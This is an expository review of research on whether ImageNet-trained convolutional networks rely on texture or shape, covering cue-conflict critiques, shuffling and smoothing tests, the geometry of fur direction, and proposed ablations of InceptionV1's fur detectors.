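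Some ordinary networks behave similarly. Brendel and Bethge rebuilt photographs as textures, keeping the Gram matrices but scrambling the layout. People found many of these pictures hard to recognise, but VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. In another test, they covered several parts of a photograph, separately and then together. For VGG-16, the effects of covering parts more than 30 pixels apart were nearly independent, as they would be in a BagNet. Deeper and more accurate networks combined information from distant parts more.

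These experiments are good evidence that local features are enough to classify many ImageNet images, but local features need not be textures. A BagNet ignores where patches lie in the image, but it processes each patch with an ordinary convolutional network, which can detect how the pixels are arranged. A 33-pixel patch could contain a small fur parting, an eye or the tip of a beak. The BagNets recognised flamingos by their beaks, and tench (a kind of fish) by the fingers of the anglers holding them.

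### Replies to the texture claim

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to the cue-conflict experiment. The transferred textures also carry colours and pieces of outline. They fill the background as well as the object, which gives a network more evidence for the texture category. People answered by clicking on icons showing object outlines, which may have steered them towards shape.

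The objection about backgrounds has independent support. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested 86 networks on cue-conflict images with the texture removed from the background. Shape scores rose substantially, about as much as they do when a network trains on repainted pictures. Part of the apparent preference for texture therefore came from the amount of texture in the images.

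Burgert and colleagues used a simpler test than cue conflict, measuring how much accuracy a network loses when one kind of information is weakened. They selected 50 photographs for each of 16 categories. They cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, and did the same with a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but largely preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. The table shows the share of the original accuracy that remained after each change.

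| Information weakened | People | ResNet-50, standard training | ResNet-50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global shape | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.3% |
| Local shape | 76.3% | 27.6% | 61.8% |
| Texture | 97.9% | 79.5% | 86.7% |
| Colour | 99.9% | 92.4% | 94.8% |

The standard network lost far more performance from the 6 by 6 shuffle than from smoothing, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape. Modern training, which runs longer and alters the photographs in more varied ways, greatly reduced the loss in performance.

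The comparison is uneven. By the paper's measures, a nearly identical filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates false edges where unrelated pieces meet. To estimate their effect, the researchers copied only the borders of the shuffled pieces onto intact photographs. With an 8 by 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 0.54 on these photographs and 0.07 on fully shuffled ones. False edges therefore explain a good part of the loss, but clearly not all of it.

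Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found further faults in the cue-conflict images. Many are hard to recognise, and people agreed poorly about which texture each image showed, with a kappa of 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Also, because the usual score is a ratio, a network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures scores the same as one that identifies 80% and 20%.

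Their replacement has separate pictures for shape and texture. Ten categories, including clocks and hourglasses, represent shape, and ten others, including strawberries and brain coral, represent texture. For each picture, they find the rank r of the correct category among all of the network's guesses and average 1/r:

```
sensitivity = average of 1/r
texture preference = texture sensitivity / (texture sensitivity + shape sensitivity)
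```

A correct first guess scores 1, and a correct second guess scores 0.5. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on the new pictures and 0.77 on cue-conflict images. When Kim's team compared versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways, the more accurate ones tended to be more sensitive to both cues.

The score of 0.49 shows that the strong preference in the older test depends heavily on how researchers build the images. It does not mean that ResNet-50 uses shape and texture equally in ordinary photographs. The score also depends on how easy the chosen shapes and textures are to recognise, and a different set of categories could raise or lower it.

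### What the studies disagree about

Doshi and colleagues reach the seemingly opposite conclusion that most vision models rely on local texture. Their main test uses visual anagrams, which are pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces, so that one arrangement might show a wolf and the other an elephant. They used a diffusion model to produce 72 pairs from nine kinds of animal, and a network scores a point only if it recognises both pictures in a pair. Guessing would succeed about 1% of the time.

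ResNet-50 scored 16.67% and the BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%. The best models, including EVA-CLIP, which was trained on images and their captions, reached 77.78%. Training on repainted pictures had made ResNet-50 classify images by shape in the cue-conflict test, but it barely improved the model's score on this test.

The findings about ResNet-50 are compatible. It kept 83% of its accuracy after the 3 by 3 shuffle, so it usually does not need the overall arrangement of an object. It usually fails on the anagrams, where only the arrangement distinguishes the two pictures. The anagrams are the better test of whether a viewer is insensitive to arrangement, because people also did well after the 3 by 3 shuffle, so recognising a shuffled object does not show this.

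The disagreement is mostly about what to call the contents of a piece. Doshi and colleagues use anagram pieces 64 pixels wide and call whatever is inside them local texture. Burgert and colleagues cut pictures into pieces of about 37 pixels and say that this destroys local shape. An eye about 50 pixels wide would count as texture in the first study, because it can fit inside one piece, but as shape in the second, because the cuts would divide it.

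A BagNet succeeds with 33-pixel patches because it learned to classify from small patches. ResNet-50 learned from whole photographs and could come to depend on larger features, which would explain why it fails when someone shuffles pieces of about the same size. Small patches can therefore be sufficient for the task even if an ordinary network doesn't rely on them.

Other disagreements are substantive. Kim and colleagues object that the smoothing test does not fully account for fine texture. Some researchers still accept the original claim. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, start from the premise that artificial vision relies heavily on texture. They trained networks on pictures that started blurred, pale and low in contrast and gradually improved, as a child's vision does. In the version they tuned most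 strongly for shape, ResNet-50's shape score rose from 0.34 to 0.90.

This result comes from cue-conflict images, so the objections to those images apply. However, a version of the network also did better on a separate test with abstract shapes hidden in scenes, naming the shape in 36.21% of pictures, compared with 8.71% for a network with ordinary training, so the evidence of improvement does not come from the cue-conflict test alone. Together with the effects of repainted pictures and modern training, this suggests that the balance between shape and texture depends largely on training and is not a fixed property of convolutional networks.

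None of the newer experiments settles the question for InceptionV1. Burgert's team did not test it, and the results for ResNet-50 changed a lot when only the training changed.

### Texture in dog breeds

Average results can also hide large differences between categories. When Burgert and colleagues extended their test to all 1,000 ImageNet categories, recognition depended more on local shape than on texture in 88% of them. The Chesapeake Bay retriever, a dog with a dense, wavy coat, was among the categories with unusually high reliance on texture. Smoothing also did more damage overall than in the earlier test, leaving an average of 62% of the accuracy in each category. This is probably because the earlier test put all dogs in one category, and a dog without visible hairs is still easy to tell from a truck.

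Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, compared six sets of pictures by smoothing away fine detail and measuring how similar the result was to the original. A score of 1 means no change. Sketches scored 0.999, a collection of textures 0.709 and photographs of dog breeds 0.699, the lowest of the six.

They then compared a standard version of a network called ResNeXt-50 with one whose filter weights were spaced further apart, which makes a network rely more on shape. They retrained only the last layer for each set. The shape-biased version was more accurate on sketches (57.6% against 54.5%) but much less accurate on dog breeds (45.0% against 71.5%).

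This fits the conjecture by Olah's group that the fur detectors exist because ImageNet contains so many dogs, but the evidence is indirect. Filters with widely spaced weights skip neighbouring pixels, so they may lose details of the eyes and nose as well as the coat. The experiment also does not show whether the useful information is the angle of the hair or only its length, colour and curl.

### Whether a fur parting is texture or shape

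Fur partings are a useful test of these categories, though none of the four main studies uses them as one. The table below applies each study's definitions to straight combed fur and to a parting, so its entries are inferences.

| Study | Test for texture | Straight combed fur | A single parting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues | statistics that stay the same across the region | texture | not texture, though a texture may contain many partings |
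| Burgert and colleagues | repetitive patterns and fine detail, which smoothing weakens | texture | texture when smoothed, shape when shuffled |
| Kim and colleagues | a pattern that repeats in patches of various sizes | texture | shape, because it does not repeat |
| Doshi and colleagues | content that stays inside a piece | texture | texture if it fits in one piece, otherwise arrangement |

The difficulty is clearest in the suppression tests. A bilateral filter replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, giving less weight to those with a very different brightness. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 255 and a hair differs from the coat around it by 50. In a greyscale picture, with the filter's standard formula and the setting of 170 that Burgert's team used, the difference in brightness reduces the weight by only about 4%:

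```
exp(−50² / (2 × 170²)) ≈ 0.96
```

The filter therefore blends the hair into the coat, which weakens the strokes of both combed fur and a parting. The study counts any resulting loss of accuracy as reliance on texture.

Shuffling affects the same parting differently. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a 6 by 6 grid gives pieces about 37 pixels across. A fur detector with a receptive field of 91 pixels always spans at least two borders between pieces in each direction. Even if a piece contains part of the parting line, the fur around that piece now comes from elsewhere in the picture. The study counts this loss as reliance on shape. The same fur detector could contribute to both results, depending on which alteration stopped it from responding.

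Straight combed fur survives shuffling much better. If the whole coat lies at 60 degrees, every piece still has strokes at 60 degrees after it moves. But Burgert and colleagues also disrupt shape by rotating each piece in place. This changes the angle of the fur, yet shuffling and rotation both get a perfect score of 1.000 on their measures of texture preservation.

The reason lies in how they define the score. It combines two ratios:

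```
local variance = min(1, V(altered) / V(original))
high-frequency energy = min(1, H(altered) / H(original))
```

V is the average variance of brightness inside small windows, and H is the share of the picture's energy in waves finer than a chosen threshold. Neither depends on angle, because strokes at 60 and 150 degrees have the same variance and H counts every sufficiently fine wave regardless of direction. False edges at the borders can increase both quantities, but the limit of 1 hides any increase.

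Square pieces fit back into the grid only if they turn by a multiple of 90 degrees. If each piece of a coat combed at 60 degrees turns by a random multiple of 90 degrees, about half the pieces end up at 60 degrees and half at 150. For gradients of length 1, the structure tensor averaged over the coat is then Jxx = 0.5, Jyy = 0.5 and Jxy = 0, so the coherence drops from 1 to 0. By this measure, rotation destroys the coat's overall orientation, even though the texture is intact according to the study's score.

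This does not overturn the study's main result, because the comparison between people and ResNet-50 used shuffling, which keeps stroke angles, and most of the 16 categories have no fur. It does mean that "shape" in these tests includes everything the texture score misses, such as the direction of a texture.

Oriented fur falls between texture and shape, because its strokes are fine and repetitive but their direction can vary with the form of the body. The original cue-conflict study defines an object's shape as the contours that describe its three-dimensional form, including those inside its outline. Under that definition, hairs that follow the curve of a flank might count as part of the animal's shape.

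Cue-conflict images cannot test whether a network uses fur direction to judge the form of a body. On a real dog, the direction of the fur follows the form of the body beneath it. Style transfer puts one animal's coat on another object's outline using Gram matrices, which do not specify how the hair should lie on the new form. Fur direction in such an image is therefore an unreliable guide to form.

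### Fur direction as a clue to form and pose

The argument that fur direction could help recognition assumes that hair grows in a fairly predictable direction at a given point on the body. On a short-haired dog, for example, it mostly runs from the head towards the tail and down the legs. The assumption is reasonable for smooth coats but weak for curly or very long ones.

The next step is geometry. The angle of a hair in a photograph depends on how the hair grows and on how the skin is tilted relative to the camera. Suppose a patch of skin faces the camera and its hair lies at angle θ. If the patch turns about a vertical axis by an angle σ, horizontal distances in the picture shrink by a factor of cos σ, while vertical distances stay the same. The hair then appears at an angle θ′, where

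```
tan θ′ = tan θ / cos σ
```

Hair at 45 degrees appears at about 49 degrees when the skin turns by 30 degrees, and at about 63 degrees when it turns by 60. Evenly combed hair on a rounded body therefore looks steeper towards the sides, and how quickly it steepens depends on the body's curvature. The formula ignores perspective, which matters little for a small patch far from the camera. Exactly horizontal or vertical hair keeps its angle however far the skin turns, so its angle gives no clue to the curvature, although vertical hairs look closer together.

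However, a single angle is ambiguous, because strokes at 63 degrees could be hair at 63 degrees on skin that faces the camera or hair at 45 degrees on skin that is turned away. The straightest-path assumption that *From Contour to Texture* attributes to human vision could resolve this, since under it any bend in the picture must come from the surface. A trained network might instead learn typical coat patterns from many photographs of dogs. Either way, the network would have to combine angles from several places.

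Fur could also help a network recognise pose. If the hair on a dog's neck lies at 60 degrees in one photograph, it lies at 120 degrees in the mirror image. Units that distinguish these angles could contribute to the separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads. Horizontal hair along the flank looks the same in both pictures unless the tips are visible. A parting might be more useful on the face. If the hair on a dog's forehead lies away from the midline on both sides, a front view shows both sides of the parting, while a side view shows mostly one.

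This argument depends on the network detecting the angle of fur. The survey's account of the fur detectors supports this, within the limits already described. The argument also depends on later layers using the angle to determine form, pose or breed, and no published evidence shows that they do. Outlines, eyes and snouts also indicate which way a dog is facing, so a network that detects these may gain little from the angle of its fur.

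So the information is there, and InceptionV1 probably has units that can pick up some of it. If the network uses this information, the benchmarks described above would probably not detect it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their shape pictures may not fully capture three-dimensional form, and that the problem of completely separating texture from impressions of shape is still unsolved.

### Testing whether recognition depends on the fur detectors

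Even if everything the 2020 survey says about the fur detectors is true, they may not affect what the network recognises. A unit can respond reliably to a pattern while the layers above give it little weight, or while other units supply the same information. The survey's reasoning about gradient descent suggests that the units probably do something useful, but it does not show that the network uses them for the angle of the fur.

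Ablation, which means disabling part of a network and measuring the change in its behaviour, would test this directly. There seems to be no published ablation of the fur detectors. The simplest version would hold each fur detector at its average response over many photographs. This disrupts the network less than setting the detector to zero, which may be an unusual value for that unit. A fall in accuracy on dog breeds would show that the network uses these units for something.

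To separate the effect of the fur's angle from that of its presence, one could instead replace each fur detector's response at each position in the image with the family's average there, adjusted for how strongly each unit usually responds. The next layer would still receive a signal that fur parts at that position, but not at which angle. One could also swap the responses of detectors for opposite partings, so that a V produces the activity normally produced by an upside-down V. The table lists the expected results in each case.

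| Change to the fur detectors | Network does not use them | Network uses them only to find fur | Network uses the angle too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold each unit at its average | no loss | loss | loss |
| Give each unit the family's response at that position | no loss | little loss | loss |
| Swap opposite partings | no loss | little loss | loss, possibly larger |

The researchers should measure accuracy separately for dogs, other furry animals and objects without fur, and record how the units for left-facing and right-facing heads respond. They should also make the same changes to equally large groups of other units from the five-by-five branch, since disturbing almost any part of a network can reduce accuracy. Olah and colleagues argue that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights, so the researchers should ideally write down the effects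 they expect on the head units beforehand.

A small loss from removing the fur detectors would be hard to interpret. If features for fur partings extend across several branches, as many features of mixed3b do, the remaining units could make up for the missing ones. A large loss could also mislead if the detectors respond to something else that the network depends on. Comparing the losses for furry animals and furless objects would help reveal this.

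An experiment on photographs would not require choosing the right units. One could divide a dog's coat into small squares, leaving its outline, eyes and nose untouched, and rotate every square by 90 degrees in one version and by 180 degrees in another. Both versions would have false edges along the borders of the squares, but only the 90-degree rotation would change the angle of the strokes. If the network recognised the breed or pose less well in the 90-degree version than in the 180-degree version, the angle of the strokes would be the most likely reason.
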